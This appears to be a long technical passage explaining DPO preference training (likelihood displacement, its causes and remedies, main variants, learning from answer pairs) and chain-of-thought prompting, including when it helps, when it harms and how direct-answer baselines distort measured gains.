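Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, other answers must have become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training, even as the loss falls. Displacement is harmless if the answers that become more likely are just as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings of it, but they may be much worse.

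Razin and colleagues showed that this can happen with one prompt and single-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" also made the exact token "Yes" less likely, but the tokens that gained were variants of the same word.

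The explanation lies in how a network scores tokens. It summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state, and compares this with a stored list for each token. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. Take a made-up example in which each list has only one number, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so training moves the hidden state upwards. When the hidden state rises by 1, the score for "Never" falls by 2, the score for "No" falls by 1 and the score for "Yes" rises by 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both, because the subtraction cancelled out the negativity that "No" and "Never" share.

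For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

where $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, and the angle brackets denote multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A higher score means more similar answers. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more its chosen answers lost probability, while in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

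In their most worrying experiment, they took two models that already refused many harmful requests, sampled two answers to each request and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs contained two similar answers, like "No" and "Never". Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

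Choosing more distinct pairs was the most effective remedy. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Another option is to add an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The extra term directly penalises any loss of probability for the chosen answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the outcome in which both answers became less likely would have a loss 0.3 higher than the one in which the chosen answer became more likely. The term also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

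Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary use, since DPO often improves general instruction following. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the exact effect of displacement in practice is not well known, but that it may be a reason online methods can do better than standard DPO.

### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy. DPO finds it only if the preference pairs cover the answers that matter, the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices, and the policy is flexible enough to represent the optimum. None of these conditions holds fully in practice.

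If the preference data has poor coverage, DPO puts almost no constraint on the policy's behaviour outside that data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference model gives equal probability, and annotators have compared only A and B. A policy with probabilities of 66%, 33% and 1% has the same DPO loss as one with 2%, 1% and 97%, because A is twice as likely as B in both. If C is a bad answer, the second policy gives a bad answer 97% of the time. In RLHF, that policy would generate C almost every time during training, so the reward model would score C and the KL penalty would increase as the policy moved away from the reference model. The reward model might still score C wrongly if its training data contained nothing similar.

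For this reason, Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. If the pairs came from another model that isn't available, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers so that its outputs resemble the data. Online versions of DPO collect pairs on new answers during training.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a group in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. RLHF's reward model usually has the same limitation, but DPO is more prone to overfitting. When only one person has judged each pair, the data make every choice look certain, and the model can give a choice a probability of one only if the margin between the two scores is infinite. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which DPO's implicit rewards grew towards infinity,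 often leaving even the chosen answers with a probability near zero. A reward model can overfit in a similar way, but its scores stay fixed while the policy trains, so the KL penalty still has a finite reward to balance.

The labels also don't show how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert points out that DPO treats every pair equally, whether the annotator saw a slight difference or a huge one. Srivastava and Aggarwal add that noisy or reversed labels can distort the policy.

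The derivation requires a flexible policy, meaning that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A real network has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each comparison appears in the data.

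The counterexample has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number, $\theta$. The answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising $\theta$ makes the first answer more likely and the second, and best, answer less likely. The reference model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each answer a probability of one third. Most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.5$, the average reward is 1.88, below the reference model's 2.00. RLHF maximises average reward directly, so it would lower $\theta$. At $\theta = -0.5$, the average reward is 2.20. More data would not help DPO here, because the error does not come from the labels.

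A model with billions of weights is much less constrained than this, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how large it is in practice. Gopalan and colleagues also propose AuxDPO, a modified method that adds extra variables to the loss to make up for the network's limits. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched people's preferences better than DPO, which suggests that the problem has some practical effect.

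Yang and colleagues raise a different concern, which arises when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. At the optimum, the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities is

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)}{\beta}$$

If the reference gap is −8, the rewards differ by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the new gap is −3. DPO's loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, but the rejected answer is still about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the answers people chose are now more likely than the ones they rejected. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough for the chosen answer to end up more likely. But the formula describes RLHF's optimum, and they acknowledge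 that RLHF would also leave the rejected answer more likely here, so the example is better evidence of a limit in the objective the two methods share than of a difference between them.

### What the main variants change

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. In the table, $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the two answers' log-probabilities under the policy, and $n_c$ and $n_r$ are their lengths in tokens.

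| Method | Loss | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r))$ | |
| IPO | $\left(\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | Aims for a fixed gap |
| KTO | $1 - \sigma(\beta(\Delta - z))$ for a good answer; $1 - \sigma(\beta(z - \Delta))$ for a bad one | Needs no pairs |
| SimPO | $-\log \sigma\left(\beta \frac{\ell_c}{n_c} - \beta \frac{\ell_r}{n_r} - \gamma\right)$ | Averages over tokens and drops the reference model |
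| ORPO | $-\frac{\ell_c}{n_c} - \lambda \log \sigma(\log o_c - \log o_r)$ | Combines SFT and preference training |

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the gap from growing without limit by setting a target for it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is 5, equal to the gap in the worked example. IPO's loss would be zero at that point and would rise if the gap grew further, whereas DPO would continue to widen it.

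Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up. In the loss, $\Delta$ is the answer's change in log-probability and $z$ is an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. The loss for a good answer falls as $\Delta$ rises above $z$. The full version also weights good and bad answers separately, which helps when one kind is much more common.

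Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. DPO adds up changes over all the tokens, so raising every token's log-probability by 0.02 contributes 2 for an answer of 100 tokens and 10 for one of 500. Averaging removes this advantage for longer answers. SimPO also sets a target, $\gamma$, for how far the chosen answer should be ahead of the rejected one.

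Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) is meant to replace both SFT and DPO with a single stage. The first term of its loss is the usual SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the odds, $o = p/(1-p)$, of the chosen and rejected answers, where $p$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities.

Switching to a variant of DPO doesn't necessarily prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues also observed it with IPO and extended their analysis to SimPO, but left KTO and ORPO for future work. Lambert considers the choice of variant far less important than the initial model and the data.

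### Learning from the difference between two answers

SFT on a poor answer teaches the model to write poor answers, but DPO can use the same answer to improve the model if it is paired with a worse one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference in quality between the two answers, the delta, can be enough to improve a model that is already better than both.

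The first experiment measured the number of bold headings per answer, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. These controls show that the difference within the pairs caused the effect, and the increase to 81.1 shows that DPO can extrapolate far beyond its data.

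The effect on general quality was much smaller in a similar test. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller 3B model, so the training data contained no answers better than it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose by 0.4 points. SFT on its own answers lowered the average by 1.2 points, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it by 0.7.

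In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues started with the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers had built their preference data with much larger models and used GPT-4o as the judge. They replaced those data with pairs of answers, always marking the one from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored only 57.5.

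Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the average delta rose to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two combinations, each pairing a 72-billion-weight model's answers with those of another large model, made the trained model worse. During that training, the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that even the rejected answers were better than what the model could write, so DPO was training it to avoid good behaviour.

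They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. In this setting, each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the two teachers points partly in the correct direction, even if both are poor. The rest of the difference is error, but in a space with many dimensions it rarely lines up with the student's errors. If training goes on too long, however, the student starts to learn the teachers' mistakes. The proof doesn't extend to language models, but it explains how a model can improve by learning from the difference between two poor examples.

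*Olmo 3* used this approach for its Think models. It took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, then compared DPO on the pairs with further SFT on the chosen answers alone. Both runs started from the same SFT checkpoint with seven billion weights. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks and the individual scores on four of them, which cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), programming (LiveCodeBench), general knowledge (MMLU) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

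| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Further imitation lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven but lowered MMLU, IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The chosen answers were not weak like those in the earlier experiments, because they came from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The developers conjecture that these answers were still worse than the material the checkpoint had already learned from. The comparison changes both the training method and the presence of rejected answers, so the evidence linking the gain to the delta comes from the controls in the experiments by Geng and colleagues.

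More direct evidence comes from Olmo 3's Instruct models. The developers tried to improve an older preference dataset by using stronger models to write the answers and a stronger GPT model to judge them. The average score after DPO was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old data. Both answers in a pair were now usually good, so there was little contrast between them. Adding answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with pairs from a large and a small Qwen model gave 60.4.

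DPO learns from every consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including unintended ones, so pairs can pass on sycophancy as well as skill. Length is the most familiar example. Larger models write longer answers, which AI judges tend to prefer, so a policy trained on such pairs becomes wordier. For the chat and multi-turn parts of the Instruct data, *Olmo 3* kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the more concise model did better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

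The developers also had to decide when to stop training. Scores on AlpacaEval, a chat test, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until the model had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell. AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point. They therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

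## How chain-of-thought prompting works and when it helps

RLHF and DPO need training data and many updates to a model's weights, but anyone can try chain-of-thought prompting on a single question. Wei and colleagues asked a model how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a final answer. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 left 3 apples, added 6 and correctly answered 9.

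Someone has to write those examples, but four months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model can produce the working without them. For the apple question, their prompt would be the question followed by "Let's think step by step" as the opening words of the answer, which makes a series of steps the most likely continuation. They then ran the model again on the prompt and its output, with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" added at the end, and took the first number that followed as the answer.

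The table shows the percentage of questions an InstructGPT model answered correctly with each kind of prompt. Both tests consist of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and those in GSM8K are harder.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |

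These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* that Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, answers 88.6% of GSM8K questions correctly when given only the question. In 2022, Wei and colleagues saw gains from chain-of-thought prompting only in models with around 100 billion weights, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Models with seven or eight billion weights can now benefit too.

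### Why written steps help

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before choosing that token. To answer the apple question directly, it has to subtract 20 and add 6 before it writes anything. If it writes out the steps, the network runs again for every token, and each result becomes part of the input to the next run. After "23 − 20 = 3", the network only has to add 3 and 6.

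Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra runs alone were enough by having models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the problem's equation. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers, so the content of the steps seems to matter. They also had models give the answer before the reasoning, to see whether the prompt merely helped them retrieve relevant knowledge. This also made little difference. Writing only an equation before the answer helped on problems with one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is a large part of the difficulty.

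They then read 100 chains that LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, had written for GSM8K questions. Fifty chains ended in a correct answer, and 48 of those were also logically and mathematically sound. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 were almost right, with an arithmetic error or a missing step.

However, a model doesn't necessarily go back over its steps when it states the answer. Researchers sometimes test this by altering a finished chain and checking whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points out a flaw in such tests when the chain ends with a line such as "The answer is 9". Models with 3 to 32 billion weights tended to follow that line rather than work the answer out again from the steps. Yet the answer was not settled early in the chain, which suggests the models had used the steps while writing them.

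*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) suggests that a model can often reach an answer in far fewer tokens than it normally uses. Mehrafarin and Konstas shifted the hidden state at the end of a direct prompt, just before the model began its answer, in a direction calculated from the model's own chains of thought for the same question. Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting reached 69% and used ten times as many tokens. The method isn't a practical replacement, because finding the direction requires chains of thought for that question and knowledge of the correct answer.

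### Voting over several chains

One mistake can spoil a chain. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) therefore has the model write several chains for the same question and takes the most common answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a]$$

Here $K$ is the number of chains, $a_k$ is the final answer of chain $k$, and the sum counts the chains that end in answer $a$. The chains must differ, so the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.

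The method relies on correct chains reaching the same answer while wrong ones reach different answers, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The vote can therefore pick the right answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and each of 14 wrong answers 5% of the time. In 40 chains, the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about 2.

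Voting lowers accuracy when the chains reach the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If the right answer still appears in 30% of chains but one mistake appears in 35%, the mistake becomes increasingly certain to win as the number of chains grows. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong chains give the same answer. With three votes, a model that is right 60% of the time improves to 65%, while one that is right 40% of the time falls to 35%.

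Voting produced large gains on average in 2022. Kojima and colleagues list GSM8K scores for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, of 56.9% with worked examples and 74.4% with voting added. With only the step-by-step phrase, voting raised the score from 43.0% to 70.1%. The original experiments used up to 40 chains, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the point of diminishing returns at about that number. Generating 40 chains costs about 40 times as much as generating one. Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work directly for essays.

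### Where it helps

Most of the early successes were in mathematics. To find out how far they extended, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking which objects have moved), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. They don't count this as a success, because writing out steps takes extra computing that might have brought a similar improvement if used another way.

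Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or no gain on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, up to 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, but the result shows how an average over a mixed benchmark can hide where the gain comes from.

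Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people, which overstates the true number by 20%. The plan is a short program that divides 48 by 1.2. The models wrote such programs and then either gave the answer directly, worked through the program step by step, or had a computer run it. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Working through the program helped much more, especially in mathematics, and running it on a computer was better still in most cases. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by keeping track of calculations, which ordinary software does more reliably.

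The exceptions included StrategyQA, whose questions require combining facts, and MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. Several models did better on these datasets with chain-of-thought prompting. Both were designed to require several steps of reasoning. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the gains may be larger or smaller for current models.

### When it does nothing or does harm

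Later work has found that chain-of-thought prompting lowers most models' accuracy on some tasks. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested 95 models on clinical text, and 82 scored lower when prompted this way. The losses were smaller for more capable models, and performance fell as the reasoning got longer.

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) looked at individual answers from MedGemma, a model trained on medical text. Across 4,183 questions, chain-of-thought prompting turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into correct ones, lowering accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. In one case of organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the condition and the antidote, atropine, but then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would have made the patient worse. The paper suggests that step-by-step reasoning may override patterns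 the model had already learned, but the counts alone can't confirm that explanation.

Some losses come more from the form of the answer than from the reasoning. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models written descriptions of household scenes. On questions that required imagining the scene from another viewpoint, a step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by about 16 points. In another task, models had to describe the scene in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. With the reasoning prompt, the share of valid JSON fell for 11 of the 13 models, including a drop from 70.4% to 7.3% for Mistral 7B. Pan and colleagues suspect that the reasoning used up space the models needed for the JSON. A developer might avoid this by asking for the reasoning first and the formatted answer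 in a separate request, much as Kojima and colleagues did.

A similar problem may explain results on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about court decisions. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of seven of nine models by 8.8 to 37.2 points. The paper suggests that these models lost track of the multiple-choice format as they reasoned. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.2 points. On another legal task, chain-of-thought prompting raised a Nemotron model's score by 43.8 points, largely because its answers without it had often been in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

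Format problems can thus create apparent gains as well as losses. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues tested a model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing should score about 50%. The model scored 12.7% when it answered directly and 54.8% with the step-by-step phrase. But when they changed the words that introduced the final answer to "The answer is", direct answers scored 54.3%. The original direct score was so far below chance that most of the answers were probably in the wrong form, and the apparent gain of 42 points had little to do with reasoning.

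### Models that already write out their steps

In 2022, a model given only a question usually answered without writing out steps. Many models now write out steps without being asked, because developers have trained them to. Asking these models for steps therefore helps less, and giving them worked examples can make their answers worse.

Pushkin and colleagues measured both effects on GSM8K with three models from 2024. Mathstral was trained specifically for mathematical reasoning. The last column gives the best score across several versions of the prompt, with human-written solutions from the dataset as examples.

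| Model | Question only | Step-by-step phrase | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The phrase raised scores by about two points for the models that already tended to write out steps, and by 14 points for Llama, which sometimes gave an answer before trying to justify it. Worked examples helped Llama but lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the examples' style and format distracts a model that has its own way of solving problems. Most of the loss disappeared when the examples came from Mathstral's own correct solutions.

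Scores also depend on how the final answer is extracted. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's special answer marker and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final number.

Telling a model to "think step by step" adds even less if it was trained to reason at length before every answer. A 2025 report by Lennart Meincke and colleagues found that the benefit was negligible for such models and larger for others, especially older or smaller ones. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the phrase still helped four reasoning models recall facts. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the gains were 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions. The same models gained nothing on mathematics, perhaps because they had already learned to reason well about it in training. A 40-item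 clinical test in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found changes of +5 points for DeepSeek R1, zero for Gemini 2.5 and −0.5 for OpenAI's o3, but the test was too small to distinguish these results from chance.

It can be hard to stop such models from reasoning in writing. Some have a switch that turns off a separate reasoning section, but the steps may then appear in the answer instead. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found explicit reasoning in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended mathematics questions with the switch off. In one of their examples, they asked Qwen3 32B to find the area of a rectangle from its diagonal and to give the final answer without any reasoning, but it still wrote out the algebra. When they gave it a proposed area and asked only whether this was correct, it followed the same instruction and answered "yes".

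Suppressing the steps lowers accuracy. Across five models, a strict request for only the answer raised the share of open-ended questions that got a bare answer from almost zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. In a separate test on four models, Lei and colleagues wrote the beginning of the answer for the model to continue, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Some of that drop may come from the unusual way of starting the reply, but it suggests that "direct" answers often owe much of their accuracy to written reasoning.

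### Requested and forced direct answers

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the accuracy with the prompt minus the accuracy of direct answers, so it looks smaller than it is if the direct answers also contain reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four had constrained the length or form of the direct answer. The rest either asked for a direct answer or gave no instruction, so the model could still write out its reasoning.

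To find out how much this matters, they tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters under three conditions. In the chain-of-thought condition, they added "Let's think step by step". In the requested direct-answer condition, they asked for only the final answer. In the forced direct-answer condition, they also started the answer box in the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens, enough for a few words. The questions came from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates in each condition so that the result would not depend on a lucky choice of wording.

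Ariel and colleagues called a requested answer long if it exceeded 16 tokens. On average, 43% of answers were long on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share of long answers ranged from 0% to 100% across models. When they gave a stricter instruction not to show any working under any circumstances, a third of the answers were still long.

Some of the long answers only repeated the question and contained no reasoning. An AI judge, checked against two human raters, found at least one real reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in no more than 1% of the short ones. The steps improved accuracy. On MATH-500 questions where the requested answer was long, that answer was correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a forced answer and 46.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt.

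The largest model developers often offer their flagship models only through an online interface, so Ariel and colleagues also tested one of these, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, the chain-of-thought prompt raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with requested direct answers and by 16.0 points compared with forced ones. Accuracy with the prompt was the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the direct answers, 79% of which were long when the model was free to write.

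A simple calculation connects the two gains. Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with a chain-of-thought prompt, $F$ its accuracy with forced answers, and $w$ the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then the accuracy with requested answers is

$$R = wC + (1 - w)F$$

Subtracting this from $C$ gives the gain over requested answers:

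$$C - R = (1 - w)(C - F)$$

For Qwen4-Max, this is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. A developer can make this correction easily because counting long answers requires no answer key.

The correction is only approximate. Long answers were less accurate than chain-of-thought answers on MATH-500, and models wrote more long answers on harder questions, but the formula is the same for all questions. The correction failed on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many correct answers there are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning, and the chain-of-thought prompt hardly helped on these questions.

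### What this means for comparing models

Models vary widely in how often they write out their reasoning, so the choice of baseline can change which model gains more. If they all did so equally often, it would change every gain in the same proportion and the order would stay the same. Suppose two models both score 60% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The first scores 20% with forced answers and writes long answers to 80% of requests. The second scores 40% with forced answers and never writes long ones. Measured against forced answers, the first gains 40 points and the second 20. Measured against requested answers, the formula gives a gain of 8 points for the first and 20 for the second.

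Ariel and colleagues found such reversals in 20% of all pairs of models on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these pairs had nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs with gains more than 5 points apart on both measures also changed order. Changing only the prompt template reversed about 4–8% of pairs. The formula cut the number of reversed pairs from 84 to 24 on MATH-500, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

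The choice of baseline can also change general conclusions. Kojima and colleagues reported that larger models gain more from the step-by-step phrase. Ariel and colleagues tested this in eight model series, each containing several sizes from one developer. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series when answers were requested but in only four when they were forced. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced ones. Across all the models, those with higher direct accuracy gained much more than the others on MATH-500 when answers were forced, but hardly more when they were requested. The finding that stronger models have little left to gain may therefore partly reflect how often they reason without being asked. The report by Meincke and colleagues is open to the same doubt because it used requested answers or unrestricted replies.

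A small gain from chain-of-thought prompting has at least two possible causes: the model may not benefit from written steps, or it may already write them in its direct answers, those given without the prompt. Two models from the same base could have equal accuracy with the prompt but very different gains because post-training made one of them more likely to show its working. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to report accuracy with and without the prompt, how they obtained the direct answers, and how many of those answers were long.

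Forced answers aren't a neutral measure of ability either. Starting a model's reply for it can change its answer even when it wouldn't have shown any working. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models in the panel, rarely reasoned when asked for a direct answer, but its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% with requested answers to 50.7% with forced ones. The requested baseline also depends heavily on wording. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the request on GSM8K, 13% of pairs changed order, compared with 1% under forced answers.

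The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to add a step-by-step prompt to a product should compare it with the direct answers the product would otherwise give, including any reasoning in them. Ariel and colleagues estimated the effect of using the wrong baseline for a team that gives the chain-of-thought prompt only to the third of its models that gain most, and asks the others for a direct answer. Picking that third by gains over forced answers instead of requested ones lost the team 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500. A researcher measuring how much written reasoning contributes needs something closer to the forced baseline. That is becoming harder to obtain for commercial models, because users can no longer switch reasoning off in the current flagships of three leading developers.

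## Training a model to reason in writing

Developers have three main ways to train a model to write out its reasoning unprompted. The model can imitate chains of thought from a stronger model. It can learn from preference pairs in which one chain reaches the right answer and the other doesn't. Or it can generate its own answers and receive a reward for each one that a program verifies as correct (RLVR).

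### Imitating a stronger model

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes solutions to many questions, and another model (the student) learns to reproduce them through SFT. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were chains of thought, mostly for mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek sampled several chains per problem from a model it had already trained to reason, and kept only those that ended in a correct answer. It also discarded chains that mixed languages or were hard to read. The examples averaged more than 5,000 tokens, so the students learned to imitate long stretches of checking and changing approach as well as the calculations.

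Training a student model requires only the teacher model's text, but the teacher has to be built first. According to DeepSeek, human-written solutions are a poor substitute for that text because they often leave out reflection and checking.

### Preference pairs made of chains

A model can also learn from its own chains if developers know the correct answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B Chat and about 7,500 training questions from GSM8K. For each question, they sampled 30 solutions, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and made ten pairs, each with a right solution (chosen) and a wrong one (rejected). They added the dataset's human-written solution to the right ones so that questions the model always got wrong could also supply pairs.

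The loss adds the same SFT term to DPO as in the remedy for likelihood displacement, but divides it by the answer's length in tokens, $n_c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{n_c}$$

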